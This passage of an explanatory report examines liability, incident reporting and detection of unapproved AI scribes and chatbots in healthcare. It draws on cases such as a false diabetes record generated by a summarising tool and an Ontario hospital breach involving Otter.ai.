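NHS England's June 2025 letter, as quoted by Patient Safety Learning, placed liability for non-compliant AI scribes on the trust, the practice "or" individual clinicians. That wording leaves open who would pay in a given case. Essex LMC, a committee that represents GPs, repeated the warning in its January 2026 advice, *Due Diligence for Automated Tools*, but did not settle the question.

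A letter from NHS England can't change the law of negligence, and NHS Resolution is more reassuring. It says its indemnity still applies when staff use AI outside approved processes, provided they are caring for NHS patients in the course of their employment. A hospital doctor who relies on an unapproved chatbot is therefore unlikely to have to pay compensation herself. The scheme does not cover her defence against criminal charges if she wilfully breaks the rules and is accused of gross negligence. A consultant who uses the same chatbot in private practice would need to check his own insurance.

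Breaking an employer's rules is separate from negligence. A doctor who pastes identifiable records into a personal account may be disciplined even if the chatbot's advice was excellent, and a doctor who follows every policy can still be negligent if she signs a letter she hasn't read. The two can overlap, because NHS Resolution lists using AI outside guidance, training or regulatory approval among the likely grounds of challenge.

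Unapproved use also makes a claim harder to defend. NHS Resolution advises organisations to record which tools and versions they used. Clyde & Co recommends that clinicians record why they used a chatbot, what they asked and why they agreed with the answer. If a doctor used a personal account, the only record may be their chat history. Repeating the question a year later may produce a different answer from a different model, which makes it hard to establish what answer a more careful user would have received.

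### What suppliers owe

A hospital can negotiate an indemnity, under which the supplier agrees to cover certain losses, but a doctor who opens a free account accepts the supplier's standard terms. For consumer chatbots, these commonly include an instruction to check the output and a limit on what the company will pay. The patient hasn't agreed to those terms, so they don't affect her claim against the doctor or hospital. They mainly make it harder for the doctor to recover money from the supplier. English law doesn't let a business exclude liability for death or injury caused by its own negligence, but a claimant would still have to prove that the supplier owed a duty of care and breached it.

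The EU is making suppliers easier to sue. *Closing the AI liability gap* (2026), by Medical Protection, an organisation that supports doctors facing claims, outlines a new Product Liability Directive that member states must adopt by December 2026. The directive treats software, including standalone AI, as a product and bars suppliers from limiting their liability by contract. Courts may presume that a product was defective, or that it caused the harm, if this is at least probable but would be excessively difficult to prove. Medical Protection expects the directive to apply in Northern Ireland from 9 December 2026, but the UK government hasn't indicated plans for similar legislation in Great Britain. The Law Commission, which advises on law reform, is reviewing product liability rules.

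### Professional regulators and defence organisations

The General Medical Council (GMC), which regulates doctors in the UK, can restrict or end a doctor's right to practise. Its *Artificial intelligence and innovative technologies* states that doctors are responsible for the decisions they take when using AI. The GMC also expects the people who create, test and update a tool to remain responsible for that work, "whether developers, employers or doctors". A doctor who programs her own tool, as some in the Swedish study did, would therefore be responsible for both its design and its use.

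The GMC received eight complaints involving AI in 2025 and six in the first half of 2026, according to a news report reproduced by Patient Safety Learning. It investigated two of the 2025 complaints and closed the rest at an early stage. The Nursing and Midwifery Council received five over the same eighteen months. These numbers are tiny compared with the scale of use, but patients can complain about an AI error only if they know AI was involved.

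Medical defence organisations give stricter advice. Medical Protection tells doctors that they are responsible for making sure a scribe's notes don't omit potentially relevant information, though omissions are the type of error doctors are least equipped to catch. It also recommends informed consent for scribes, whereas NHS England accepts implied consent. An advice column in Pulse, a magazine for GPs, warns that using a clinical decision tool outside its approved scope may increase a doctor's personal liability. Medical Protection's Pallavi Bradshaw told Pulse that the national registry offers "some reassurance" but that clinicians who buy from it are "likely to remain ultimately responsible" for their actions.

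### The United States

American malpractice law varies by state, but a patient generally has to show that the doctor fell below the professional standard of care and that this caused an injury. Hospitals are usually liable for their employees' negligence, but many American doctors are independent contractors, which can make it harder to hold the hospital liable. The US has no national indemnity scheme like the NHS's, so most doctors depend on private malpractice insurance. Clyde & Co warns insurers about "silent AI", where a policy neither clearly covers nor excludes losses from AI-assisted decisions. An American doctor who uses a personal chatbot account therefore has more reason than an NHS doctor to check whether her policy covers such losses.

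The FDA's exemption for decision support also relies on clinicians to do their own review. A doctor who never opened a tool's sources might find it hard to argue later that the tool had misled her, though the experiment by Chanda and colleagues suggests that opening the sources wouldn't always have helped.

### Whether personal accountability works

Supporters of personal accountability can point out that doctors already sign letters that secretaries type and act on advice from junior colleagues. The doctor knows the patient and is often the only person who can stop a mistake. Clinical Services Journal's *Doctors using AI share thoughts on its growing use in medicine* describes GMC research in which many of the doctors interviewed felt confident about overriding AI and accepted that they remained responsible for patients. If doctors stopped being accountable for advice they got from a chatbot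 through a personal account, nobody else would be checking it.

The opposing view is that holding clinicians accountable can't make them notice errors they tend to miss. Medical Protection fears that the doctor will become a "liability sink", blamed for a system she neither designed nor controls. In its hypothetical example, a GP follows an AI tool's advice to raise a patient's dose of warfarin, a blood thinner, and the patient then has a serious bleed. Medical Protection wants developers to be strictly liable for defective AI, so that patients wouldn't have to prove negligence. As a doctors' organisation, it has an interest in moving liability away from doctors, and the GP in its example could have questioned the dose. Its argument is stronger when an AI scribe leaves out an allergy without flagging the omission.

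Fear of liability also seems to be a weak deterrent, since most of the GPs in the Nuffield Trust's survey who used tools they had obtained themselves did so despite worrying about it. The National AI Commission's members agreed, according to its minutes, that unclear liability was "a significant blocker" to AI adoption. That may be true of hospitals, which have lawyers, but it is less clearly true of individual doctors using AI on their phones.

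Personal accountability works best for errors that a doctor can see and easily check, such as an examination she never performed or a dose she can look up. It is reasonable to blame her for not reading the scribe's draft, but much less reasonable to blame her for missing an omission at the end of a long clinic, particularly if her employer chose the scribe, set the length of the clinic and never measured how many errors its staff catch. The employer and the supplier have more control over those errors and should carry more of the responsibility.

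A doctor who uses her own chatbot has a weaker case for sharing the blame with others, because she chose the tool and nobody else had a chance to test it. Her employer may still bear some of the blame if staff had asked for an approved tool and got no answer. The Health Services Safety Investigations Body (HSSIB), which investigates patient safety risks in England, has begun to examine how hospitals and national bodies understand accountability for AI scribes. HSSIB's *The use of Ambient Voice Technology in hospitals* gives the expected report date as summer 2027.

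## How incidents are reported and investigated

An error that gets past the doctor's review stays in the record until someone notices it. That person can report it through the hospital's incident system, which in England forwards reports to a national service called Learn from Patient Safety Events (LFPSE), or through vigilance, the reporting route under medical device law. Both routes depend on someone recognising that software contributed to the error, which is hard when the software is a chatbot on a doctor's phone.

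### The false diabetes record

The best-documented British case involves an approved tool. Nolan (2025), in *UK health service AI tool generated a set of false diagnoses*, reports that in 2025 a healthy London man in his mid-twenties was invited to a diabetic eye screening, although he had never had diabetes. He assumed it was an administrative mistake. The next day he happened to have a routine blood test, where the nurse questioned the diagnosis, and together they found AI-generated summaries in his notes. When he obtained his full record, he saw that the entry introducing the diabetes was labelled "generated by Annie AI".

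Annie is a tool from Anima Health that summarises incoming documents for GP practices and suggests clinical codes. The man had been to hospital with severe tonsillitis around the date of the entry, but the summary didn't mention it. Instead it described chest pain, breathlessness, probable angina and type 2 diabetes, and listed medicines with their doses. It gave the sender's address as "Health Hospital", 456 Care Road, Health City.

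An NHS representative called this a one-off case of human error, saying that a member of staff had spotted the mistakes and started to correct them, but got distracted and saved the original version. That may well be true, but it doesn't explain why the software made the mistakes. Another NHS employee told Nolan that such human errors are "fairly inevitable" if an AI system produces completely inaccurate summaries. If the practice's incident form said only that someone had saved the wrong version, a later search for AI faults would miss the case.

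This error was unusually easy to trace because the practice knew that it used Annie, Anima had registered the tool as a Class I medical device, and the entry carried the name of the software that wrote it. A paragraph that a doctor pastes in from a personal chatbot account has no such label. If the error had come from such a paragraph, the patient would have found a false diagnosis under his GP's name and might never have learned that a model wrote it.

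### How errors come to light

Patients are often the ones who notice errors. On 31 August 2026 the patient watchdog Healthwatch England warned that AI scribes were getting drug names and diagnoses wrong. The Next Web's *AI scribes are getting drug names and diagnoses wrong in NHS records* lists some of its examples. One scribe replaced a prescribed drug with a similarly named one. Another recorded that a doctor had told a patient to continue taking Prozac, which the doctor had neither prescribed nor discussed. A third left out a consultant's instruction to get a repeat prescription for migraine medicine.

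In the most serious example, a woman's summary said she had demyelination, a type of nerve damage that occurs in multiple sclerosis, when her scan result was "null demyelination". The woman, an NHS health professional, queried the result and the hospital corrected it. She said the experience was traumatising and that she was then told the diagnosis was a typo, according to a Guardian story copied into a forum thread on *Ambient AI in primary care* (Blease and colleagues, 2026). Incidents filed as typos are as hard to find later as those filed as human error.

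Patients can recognise these mistakes because they were in the room. SmarterArticles' *The Third Listener* (2026) describes a mock consultation from an August 2026 preprint by Fox and colleagues, who ran 142 consultations through three commercial scribes. The clinician suggested a rigid thumb splint, then changed to a wrist brace, but the scribe recorded the splint as applied. A real patient would know the note was wrong because she would not be wearing a splint.

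Patients may also catch omissions, which doctors find hard to spot. In a Healthwatch survey that Pharmacy Business reported, 23% of adults in England had noticed something wrong or missing in their medical records, and most of them had found missing information. The survey covered errors of every origin, so it doesn't show how many came from AI. It also doesn't show what share of errors patients find, because nobody knows how many they overlooked.

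Clinicians cannot rely on patients to catch errors in the consultations where errors are most likely. Guillaud (2026) reports in *La transcription automatique en ses limites* that Charlotte Blease, who studies AI in health care at Uppsala University, expects more mistakes when several people take part in a consultation, when the patient's history is complicated or when the patient speaks little English. A patient who struggled to follow the consultation in English will probably also struggle to check the letter.

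### The hospital's incident system

Suppose the cardiology clinic's letter leaves out a patient's penicillin allergy, and a ward nurse learns of it from him just before giving him the drug. She fills in an incident form, describing what happened and how much harm it caused. The hospital's safety team reads it and decides whether to investigate. The reporting system also sends the report to LFPSE, where national staff look for patterns across organisations.

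The threshold for reporting is low. The NHS counts as an incident any unintended or unexpected event that harmed a patient or could have, which includes the nurse's near miss. This applies even if the software isn't a medical device or the hospital didn't approve it. Under the NHS's Patient Safety Incident Response Framework, hospitals choose which incidents to investigate fully, and should normally finish each investigation within three months, or six at most.

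In the second version of its national scribe guidance, NHS England told hospitals to report safety concerns this way, and to report concerns about a medical device to the MHRA as well. It also said inspectors from the Care Quality Commission (CQC), which regulates care providers in England, may check whether staff have a proper way to report problems with new technology.

In principle, then, this route covers a doctor's personal chatbot, but the incident report may not mention it. The nurse sees a letter signed by a consultant, so she writes "allergy omitted from clinic letter". Her report is accurate, but only the consultant knows that a chatbot drafted the text. Unless the safety team asks him how he wrote it, the hospital will probably remind doctors to check allergies and close the case.

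Pennsylvania requires hospitals to report safety events to a state database. *Impact of Artificial Intelligence on Patient Safety Events* (Taylor, 2025) examines those reports for cases involving AI. Taylor's employer, the state's Patient Safety Authority (2025), says it identified very few. It warns that the true number could be higher, because its analysts may miss a case if the report doesn't mention AI or name the product. Staff may also not know that the software they used contained AI, or may not understand how it contributed to the event.

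A dedicated question on the form would help with some of these cases. In 2026 Medicare, the US public insurance programme for older people, began to give clinicians credit towards their quality scores for adding one. According to MDinteractive's *2026 MIPS IA_PSPA_34*, the new field must cover near misses as well as harm, and the practice must document how it looks for the cause of each incident and plans to prevent a repeat. The requirements cover any electronic tool used to support clinical decisions, so a general chatbot counts. However, this is one of many activities a practice can choose from.

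The question about AI use works only if staff answer it honestly. A consultant who ticks "yes" for a personal chatbot could face discipline for breaking his employer's rules, and perhaps for sending patient data to an outside company. If he doesn't disclose it, the incident looks like an ordinary mistake, which carries a much smaller penalty. Staff therefore have the strongest reason not to disclose the tools their hospital knows least about.

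### The manufacturer's duty to report

In Great Britain, stricter rules on monitoring medical devices after sale took effect on 16 June 2025. They apply to every class of device and set reporting deadlines that match those in Article 87 of the EU's Medical Device Regulation. British guidance had previously allowed manufacturers up to 30 days to report most serious incidents. In the US, Part 803 of the federal device regulations sets the reporting duties, which also apply to hospitals.

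| Who must report | What they must report | Deadline after becoming aware |
|---|---|---|
| Manufacturers in Great Britain and the EU | A serious threat to public health | 2 days |
| Manufacturers in Great Britain and the EU | A death, or an unanticipated serious deterioration in someone's health | 10 days |
| Manufacturers in Great Britain and the EU | Any other serious incident | 15 days |
| Manufacturers in the US | A death, a serious injury, or a malfunction likely to cause one if it happened again | 30 days, or 5 working days if urgent action is needed to prevent substantial harm |
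| Hospitals in the US | A death (to the FDA and the manufacturer) or a serious injury (to the manufacturer) | 10 working days |

In Great Britain and the EU, an incident is serious if it led, or might have led, to death, a serious deterioration in health or a serious public health threat. The harm can be indirect. If an AI scribe registered as a medical device leaves a penicillin allergy out of a letter and a colleague then prescribes penicillin, the prescription causes the reaction, but the omission contributes to it. A near miss can also count, so the manufacturer's duty to report remains even if a nurse stops the drug in time.

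It is less clear whether an omission is an "incident". The definition covers malfunctions, deteriorating performance, inadequate instructions and errors caused by a confusing design. A manufacturer could argue that the scribe worked normally, that its instructions warned of omissions and that the doctor should have checked the draft. The regulator could reply that a scribe hasn't performed as intended if it leaves an allergy out of a summary. EU manufacturers who are unsure must report within the deadline anyway, which favours the regulator's view.

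Manufacturers must also report trends, meaning a significant rise in the frequency or severity of less serious incidents. Trend reporting could suit language models well, because one missing "no" looks like bad luck, but a sudden increase across fifty hospitals would point to a faulty update. The manufacturer can see that increase only if hospitals report mistakes that hurt nobody.

All the deadlines start when the manufacturer becomes aware of the incident. If a hospital attributes the incident to a typo and tells nobody else, the deadlines never start. They also do not apply to products outside device law, such as ordinary summarising scribes in Great Britain and most general chatbots.

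### Yellow Card reports

Doctors and patients in the UK can report problems directly to the MHRA through the Yellow Card scheme, which is best known for side effects of medicines. Reporting is voluntary, and the threshold for reporting is lower than it is for manufacturers. Pulse's *MHRA asks GPs to report all AI inaccuracies to Yellow Card scheme* quotes the scheme's definition of an adverse incident, which includes an event that almost caused an injury or that affected someone's treatment or diagnosis. The MHRA also urged GPs to report suspected AI inaccuracies. When Pulse published the request in early August 2025, a search of the database had found no reports about AI scribes.

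The next count was only slightly higher. The MHRA received five reports in the year to the beginning of May 2026, according to Patient Safety Learning's summary of *Regulator 'missing many AI incidents'*, an article in HSJ, a magazine for health managers. The reports concerned incorrect information, errors in saving files, and patients' consent. Experts told HSJ they would have expected more, given how widely GPs use scribes.

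The reporting website may have discouraged some people from reporting. HSJ looked up the 23 scribe suppliers then registered with NHS England and found that the site recognised only three. The MHRA said people could use a separate form, and added the other 20 after HSJ asked about them. Hugh Harvey, who founded a health technology consultancy, blamed low use of the scheme partly on lack of awareness and partly on the effort that reporting takes.

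A GP who commented on the Pulse article raised a different objection. He wouldn't report a mistake that he had noticed and fixed in his own first draft, so he saw no reason to report one in an AI draft. But a fault in a scribe can affect every doctor who uses it, whereas his own slip affects his own patients, so corrected drafts contain useful information about the software. Few doctors will fill in a form for each one, though, and the MHRA would struggle to read them all if they did.

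The request, which came with advice to use only registered devices, also fits poorly with the MHRA's July 2026 guidance. That guidance exempts ordinary scribes and refers their users to NHS England. A GP could reasonably conclude that they should no longer report an ordinary scribe's errors on a Yellow Card.

### The American database

The FDA publishes device reports in its MAUDE (Manufacturer and User Facility Device Experience) database. Hospitals are required to submit some of these reports, but the requirement exempts doctors' offices, where much of the unapproved use of scribes and chatbots probably occurs.

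Lyell and colleagues (2023) analysed MAUDE reports on devices that use machine learning, including software for reading scans. According to PSNet, a US government website on patient safety, 69% of the reports involved mammography and most described near misses. The reports were made before chatbots arrived in clinics. Mammography's large share also reflects which AI products were regulated devices, and whose makers sent in reports, more than which kinds of AI cause most harm.

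Health IT accounts for only about 0.7% of the database's roughly eight million reports, or some 56,000, according to slides by Yang Gong (2023) of UTHealth Houston. Gong quotes a report of a record system that failed to flag a duplicate order for Plavix, a drug that prevents blood clots. Someone stocking a drug drawer noticed the second order before it reached the patient. Both orders were in the system, so the reporter could name the software and the function that had failed. Someone reporting that a chatbot left a drug out of a letter may have nothing comparable to point to.

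MAUDE can't provide an error rate even for regulated devices, because it counts reports and not uses. If one product has ten reports and another has none, the first might just have more users or a manufacturer that takes complaints more seriously. Makers of general chatbots have no duty to report to the FDA, so researchers studying those tools need other sources.

### ECRI's hazard list

ECRI, an American non-profit that tests medical equipment and investigates accidents, isn't bound by the legal definition of a device. It ranked the misuse of AI chatbots first among its ten health technology hazards for 2026, ahead of sudden loss of access to electronic systems and of substandard or falsified medical products. ECRI's *Misuse of AI chatbots tops annual list of health technology hazards* says ECRI chooses hazards using incident investigations, reporting databases and its own tests.

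In one test, ECRI asked a chatbot whether staff could place the return electrode over a patient's shoulder blade during electrosurgery, in which surgeons cut tissue with an electric current. The chatbot wrongly answered yes, and following this advice would have put the patient at risk of burns. ECRI says chatbots have also suggested wrong diagnoses, recommended unnecessary tests and invented body parts.

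ECRI's ranking is a judgement about where hospitals should direct their attention, so it doesn't mean that chatbots injured more people in 2025 than falsified medicines did. The chatbot entry covers general chatbots and leaves out products designed for health, such as OpenEvidence and ChatGPT Health, according to the Betsy Lehman Center's *AI chatbots top ECRI's list of health technology hazards for 2026*. Still, the list shows that an organisation can identify hazards without waiting for reports. One tester found the mistake in the answer to the electrode question without any patient being injured, whereas a Yellow Card report would have required at least a doctor who noticed the mistake.

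### From 1,000 errors to two reports

The calculation below uses illustrative rates to show how errors are lost before they reach a database. Suppose AI drafts contain 1,000 significant errors, meaning ones that could change a patient's diagnosis or treatment.

| Step | Assumed rate | Errors | Is the rate known? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Errors in drafts | – | 1,000 | Researchers have counted errors in mock consultations, but results vary widely by product |
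| Doctor corrects the error before signing | 80% | 200 remain | No published count for scribes in routine use |
| Someone notices it later | 10% of the rest | 20 | No |
| That person reports it | 10% of those noticed | 2 | Not for AI; estimates for hospital adverse events in general are often below 10% |

Two reports could therefore represent 1,000 errors in drafts and 200 in patients' records. Some of the 180 errors that nobody noticed may have contributed to a bad outcome that everyone put down to the illness.

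A hospital also can't tell from a change in the number of reports alone whether its patients are in more danger. If doctors became careless and corrected only 60% of errors, 400 would remain, 40 would come to light and staff would report four, twice as many as before. The total would also be four if doctors stayed as careful as before but staff became twice as willing to report.

For unapproved tools, the last rate is probably lower. If fear of discipline cut it from one in ten to one in fifty, it would take 5,000 errors to produce two reports. A hospital that receives no reports about personal chatbots has therefore learned almost nothing about how safe they are.

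The five Yellow Cards suggest that even the original assumptions overstate how many errors are reported. At two reports per 1,000 errors, five reports would correspond to 2,500 errors in drafts. In the tests by Asgari and colleagues, about 450 notes contained 370 major inventions and omissions. At that rate, about 3,000 notes would contain 2,500 errors. A group of 150 doctors writing 20 notes each would produce that many notes in a day, while the Yellow Cards cover a year. Newer scribes may make far fewer errors than the 2023 model in those tests, and some incidents will have gone to LFPSE instead. But only an enormous improvement could explain the whole gap, so most errors that people notice probably never reach the MHRA.

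### Reconstructing what the model did

When someone reports an error, the investigator needs to know what the tool received and what it produced. For an AI scribe, the investigator needs the recording or transcript, the first draft, the doctor's changes, the template and the model version. The first draft matters most when, for example, the final note omits a patient's allergy. If the draft included the allergy, the doctor or another program removed it. If it didn't, the investigator can check the transcript to see whether speech recognition or the language model was at fault.

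An approved scribe may hold all of this, unless the hospital deleted the recording and transcript before the error was discovered. A doctor who used a personal chatbot may have deleted the chat history, perhaps to protect the patient data in it.

The MHRA's *AI Airlock Hallucination Simulation Report* notes that a model's answer to the same question can vary, so an investigator can't establish whether the software caused an error by asking once more. Suppose a model leaves out the allergy in one draft out of 50. A single repeat would include the allergy 98% of the time, and the software would seem not to be at fault. If the investigator ran the same transcript 100 times, the chance of seeing at least one omission would be 1 − 0.98^100, or about 87%. That test takes little effort, but it needs the original transcript, the instructions and the same version of the model, which an investigator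 of unapproved use is unlikely to have.

National investigators at HSSIB began investigating ambient scribes in August 2026, after national bodies and others raised safety concerns, according to HTN's *Investigation launches into use of ambient voice technology in hospitals* (2026). They will examine how scribes have contributed, or might contribute, to harm in acute hospital care for adults. The investigation does not cover general practice, where scribes spread early. HSSIB has found indications that the ways of recognising and reporting AI incidents are "not yet mature enough" to give confidence that anyone is spotting new risks. It plans to use an analysis method developed for AI systems in general, which could later help investigate chatbots.

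HSSIB has an advantage over a hospital's own investigators because the law stops it from disclosing most of what people tell it. A doctor can therefore describe using a personal chatbot with less fear that his employer will find out. The government's Health Bill would abolish HSSIB and give its functions to the CQC. James Titcombe, who runs the charity Patient Safety Watch, argues that this would damage the independence that staff and families rely on. The government says the change would strengthen the link between learning and action. For unapproved AI, Titcombe has the better argument, because staff are unlikely to admit breaking policy to a body that also inspects their hospital.

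### Proposals for better reporting

One proposal is to let staff report an unapproved tool without punishment. In US aviation, for example, pilots can report safety problems to a system run by NASA, and the regulator generally waives penalties for accidental violations reported within ten days. A hospital could make a similar promise about chatbots, and would learn which tools its staff use and how those tools fail.

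American pilots aren't protected if they broke the rules deliberately, though, and a doctor who opens a chatbot at work does so on purpose, even if he doesn't know that his employer forbids it. A hospital would therefore have to go further than aviation does and protect clinicians from punishment for the use itself, while keeping the right to act on recklessness or a cover-up. It also couldn't promise complete secrecy if the report revealed a privacy breach. The threat of punishment discourages reports and doesn't seem to deter much use, which is a reason to offer an amnesty even though some managers will object that it rewards people who ignored the policy.

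Version logging would help investigators more than the people who report incidents. Every AI-drafted note could carry the product's name, the exact model version and a reference to the stored draft. The label on the London record shows how useful even the product's name can be. A law could require suppliers of clinical software to add this information, though a scribe company would first have to get accurate version details from its model's supplier. The law would not cover text that a doctor copies from a personal account. A hospital could ask doctors to state in the note which tool they used, but doctors who were hiding their use of a tool would not do so.

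Reports could also go to the company that trained the model. If three AI scribes share a model that tends to drop the word "no", each supplier may see only a few odd cases, while the model's developer could see the pattern and fix it for all of them. Article 55 of the EU's AI Act already requires makers of the most powerful general-purpose models to track serious incidents and report them to the EU's AI Office. The duty doesn't depend on a medical purpose, so it could apply to harm from a chatbot that device law doesn't cover. But it doesn't require hospitals to tell the developer what happened, and a hospital would have to remove patients' details before doing so.

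The MHRA's National Commission received 761 responses to its call for evidence between December 2025 and February 2026, and several called for a single national system for AI incidents. MHRA's *National Commission into the Regulation of AI in Healthcare Call for Evidence* (2026) also records that health professionals blamed workload for under-reporting, and that some didn't know the Yellow Card scheme covers devices. People chose whether to respond, so the responses can't show how common these views are. But they suggest a problem with the proposal, since staff who are too busy to use the existing systems, or don't know what they cover, may not use a new one either. A single form that sent each report to the right place would be less work for them.

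The commission's final recommendations, in September 2026, were more modest. They included improving the Yellow Card scheme and giving manufacturers a way to report declining performance, according to HTN. These reports could reveal a bad update before anyone was hurt. The commission also proposed publishing safety information for each AI device, including adverse incidents, the MHRA says. But all three measures, like the commission's staged authorisation, cover only medical devices.

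Staff may report more if they can see that it makes a difference. Members of the National AI Commission discussed giving better feedback to people who report incidents, according to its minutes. HSSIB's *Our response to the National Commission's recommendations on safe adoption of AI* (2026) calls for easy ways for patients as well as professionals to raise concerns. Patients can report an error without admitting to a policy breach, and they often notice it first. A hospital could print a contact for corrections on every AI-drafted letter and pass each confirmed error to its safety team. To cover letters that a doctor secretly drafted with a chatbot, the hospital would have to print the contact on all letters, and the safety team would have to ask how the doctor wrote them.

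## How hospitals find unapproved tools and respond

Staff have little reason to report an incident involving a tool they weren't supposed to use, so a hospital that wants to know what its clinicians are using has to check for itself. *Healthcare firms fail to monitor AI tools* (Geller, 2026) describes a report by the security firm DNSFilter, which concluded that health care providers recognise risks such as improper use by staff but don't monitor their AI tools carefully. DNSFilter sells web-filtering software, so it benefits when hospitals worry about this, but the finding is plausible because English hospitals employ few people to check software.

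### Network and browser logs

When someone opens a chatbot on a hospital computer, the network records which computer connected to which website, and when. The connection is encrypted, so the log doesn't normally contain the conversation. A security team can see that a ward computer was connected to ChatGPT for ten minutes, but not whether the user pasted in a patient's history or asked something unrelated to patients. Software installed in the browser can capture the text, but it costs more, staff may resent it, and it creates another store of patient data for the hospital to protect.

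Some of the clearest figures come from a child protection department in the Australian state of Victoria. *Investigation into the use of ChatGPT by a Child Protection worker* (2024), by the state's privacy regulator, OVIC, reports that nearly 900 employees, almost 13% of the workforce, opened the ChatGPT website between July and December 2023. That count includes anyone who looked once out of curiosity. OVIC concluded that the department had almost no way to see how staff used such tools. The department couldn't tell whether they were entering personal information or what they did with the answers.

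Logs also miss AI features inside software the hospital already uses, because the computer connects only to the usual supplier. Personal phones on mobile networks are a larger gap, because the logs could be empty even on a ward where everyone uses a chatbot.

### Calendars, expenses and notes

AI transcription tools often use the user's calendar to find and join online meetings. A hospital can check which outside apps have permission to read its staff's work calendars, compare invitation lists with current staff lists, and look for unfamiliar participants in meetings. These checks miss tools that connect to a personal calendar and can't detect a phone recording from the desk.

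Hospitals can easily search expense claims for AI subscriptions, and a search can reveal that a whole department has been paying for a scribe. But many of the tools are free, and a doctor who wants to hide her subscription can pay for it herself.

Notes sometimes contain signs of chatbot use, such as stray formatting symbols or a sudden change in a doctor's style. In the Victorian case, a legal officer reviewing a report for the Children's Court noticed deficiencies that suggested a language model had drafted it. The department then reviewed a year of cases from the same work unit and found 100 with signs that someone might have used ChatGPT.

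Such signs are weak evidence against any one person. If staff drafted 100 of 2,000 clinic letters with a chatbot, and an auditor correctly flagged 60 of them but also flagged 5% of the other 1,900, then 95 of the 155 flagged letters would have been written without a chatbot. Approved AI scribes make detection harder because their notes can read much like a chatbot's. And if a chatbot only influenced the doctor's choice of treatment, the note may contain no sign of it.

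### Asking staff and listening to patients

Of these methods, only an anonymous survey can routinely detect use on phones, because it covers staff behaviour rather than hospital equipment. It works only if staff believe it is anonymous. A form that collects ward, grade and specialty could identify a consultant if no one else matches those details. In a study by Petersson and colleagues, Swedish doctors described unapproved tools without being asked, which suggests that many clinicians will talk openly to researchers who don't employ them.

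Randomised response gives staff extra protection. Each person tosses a coin in private, answers "yes" if it lands heads, and answers truthfully if it lands tails, so nobody can treat a "yes" as a confession. If 60% of staff answer "yes", about 50 percentage points come from the coin and the other 10 come from the half who answered truthfully, so roughly 20% of staff use unapproved tools. This estimate is less precise than one from honest answers to a direct question. With 400 respondents, its margin of error is about 10 percentage points either way, compared with 4 for a direct question that everyone answers honestly.

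Patients can also help hospitals find unapproved tools. They may see a phone on the desk and ask where the recording goes, or ask why a letter mentions something nobody discussed. Reception and complaints staff could pass such questions to whoever keeps the list of approved tools. But patients can't see a chatbot that the doctor consults after the appointment, and many will assume that the hospital has approved anything used there.

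### The Ontario breach

A hospital in Ontario, Canada, found an unapproved tool without using any of these methods, when the tool emailed its output to the people on a meeting's invitation list. The Information and Privacy Commissioner of Ontario describes the incident in full in *IPC response to hospital privacy breach involving an AI scribes tool* (2025), a letter of 27 October 2025 to the unnamed hospital.

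On 23 September 2024, physicians met online for hepatology rounds to discuss patients with liver disease. Otter.ai, a general transcription tool that the hospital had not approved, joined and recorded the meeting without notice. The account belonged to a physician who had left the hospital in June 2023 and had installed the tool on his personal device in September 2024. He didn't attend the meeting, but Scassa, in *Agentic AI transcription tool triggers health information data breach*, describes his AI agent as attending.

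The physician kept receiving the meeting link for more than a year after he left the hospital, for two reasons. He had used his personal email address in the meeting group, against hospital policy, so closing his work account didn't remove him, and the meeting's organiser never took him off the invitation. Once Otter.ai could read his personal calendar, it used the link to join the meeting.

The meeting covered seven inpatients. The transcript included their names, diagnoses and treatment. The tool sent a summary, with access to the transcript, to a list of 65 people. When the hospital told them to delete it, 53 confirmed that they had done so or had never received it. The other 12 appeared to have left the hospital. The physician confirmed that he had removed hospital material from his own accounts, but he didn't respond to the hospital's request that he ask Otter.ai to delete the recording.

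The hospital reported the breach to the commissioner on 17 December 2024, twelve weeks after the meeting, and sent letters to five patients the same day. The other two had died. The hospital wrote to one patient's estate trustee and put a copy of the letter in the other's record.

It then used a firewall to block AI tools such as Otter.ai and DeepSeek on its network. In June 2025 it revised its policy to forbid unapproved AI tools for hospital work, and told staff to check participant lists and remove unapproved tools before discussing patients. New training warned of personal fines of up to $200,000. The privacy training that the physician completed in 2021 and 2022 had not covered AI.

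The firewall would not have prevented this breach, because the physician was no longer on the hospital's network. The commissioner's recommendations came closer to the cause. They included an audit of how the hospital removes access when people leave, including access to calendar invitations, and a compulsory online lobby in which the host admits each participant to any meeting about patients. The commissioner also recommended that the hospital:

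- ask Otter.ai directly to delete the patients' information, and make its privacy office responsible for such requests in future
- delete the email from the accounts of the 12 people who had not replied, and follow up any copies sent to outside addresses
- make it clearer that staff must not use personal devices for hospital work
- bring its governance of AI scribes into line with the commissioner's guidance
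- warn staff that breaches can also lead to administrative penalties.

The commissioner asked for an update by 27 January 2026.

The letter does not address whether the transcript was accurate. The guidance it cites includes testing, but as part of governing the scribes a hospital adopts. A scribe could easily attach one patient's result to another when several specialists discuss seven patients in one call. The hospital was right to ask recipients to delete their copies, since that protected the patients' privacy, but each deletion made it harder to find out whether a colleague had relied on a wrong statement.

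A privacy investigation can cover accuracy. Victoria's privacy principles require organisations to take reasonable steps to keep personal information accurate, so OVIC examined what ChatGPT had contributed to the court report. The child's father had reportedly used a doll for sexual purposes, and the report described the doll as one of the parents' strengths, under "age-appropriate toys". OVIC found that the department had breached both the accuracy principle and the security principle, although the mistake didn't change the outcome of the case.

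### One tool, several hospital policies

Monument Health, which operates in South Dakota and Wyoming, blocked OpenEvidence because one physician had used it with more than 100 patient records. Its chief information officer, Patrick Woodard, faced objections to the block, according to ICT&health. Monument was concerned about how the tool handled patient data. But the records also identified patients whose care a wrong answer could have affected, and a hospital in this position could review a sample of those records.

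MaineHealth warns staff who open OpenEvidence but lets them continue. MaineHealth's *Do NOT enter PHI or other sensitive data into OpenEvidence* (PHI is protected health information) says that it tried to negotiate a business associate agreement with the company but doesn't have one. OpenEvidence advertises itself as compliant with US privacy law once a user accepts its agreement, but an agreement with one clinician doesn't cover MaineHealth's data. Doctors could easily miss that distinction because the compliance claim appears on the product, while the exception comes from their employer.

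Other health systems have adopted the tool. Cedars-Sinai (2026) announced in May that its clinicians could use OpenEvidence with information from patient records. NewYork-Presbyterian's *OpenEvidence and NYP CU and WCM expand clinical AI tools* describes a deployment across all its hospitals and care sites. Mount Sinai adopted it because doctors "were asking for it", according to its chief clinical innovation officer, Nicholas Gavin, in Fierce Healthcare's *OpenEvidence launches hands-free voice AI feature, expands hospital footprint with Cedars-Sinai tie-up*.

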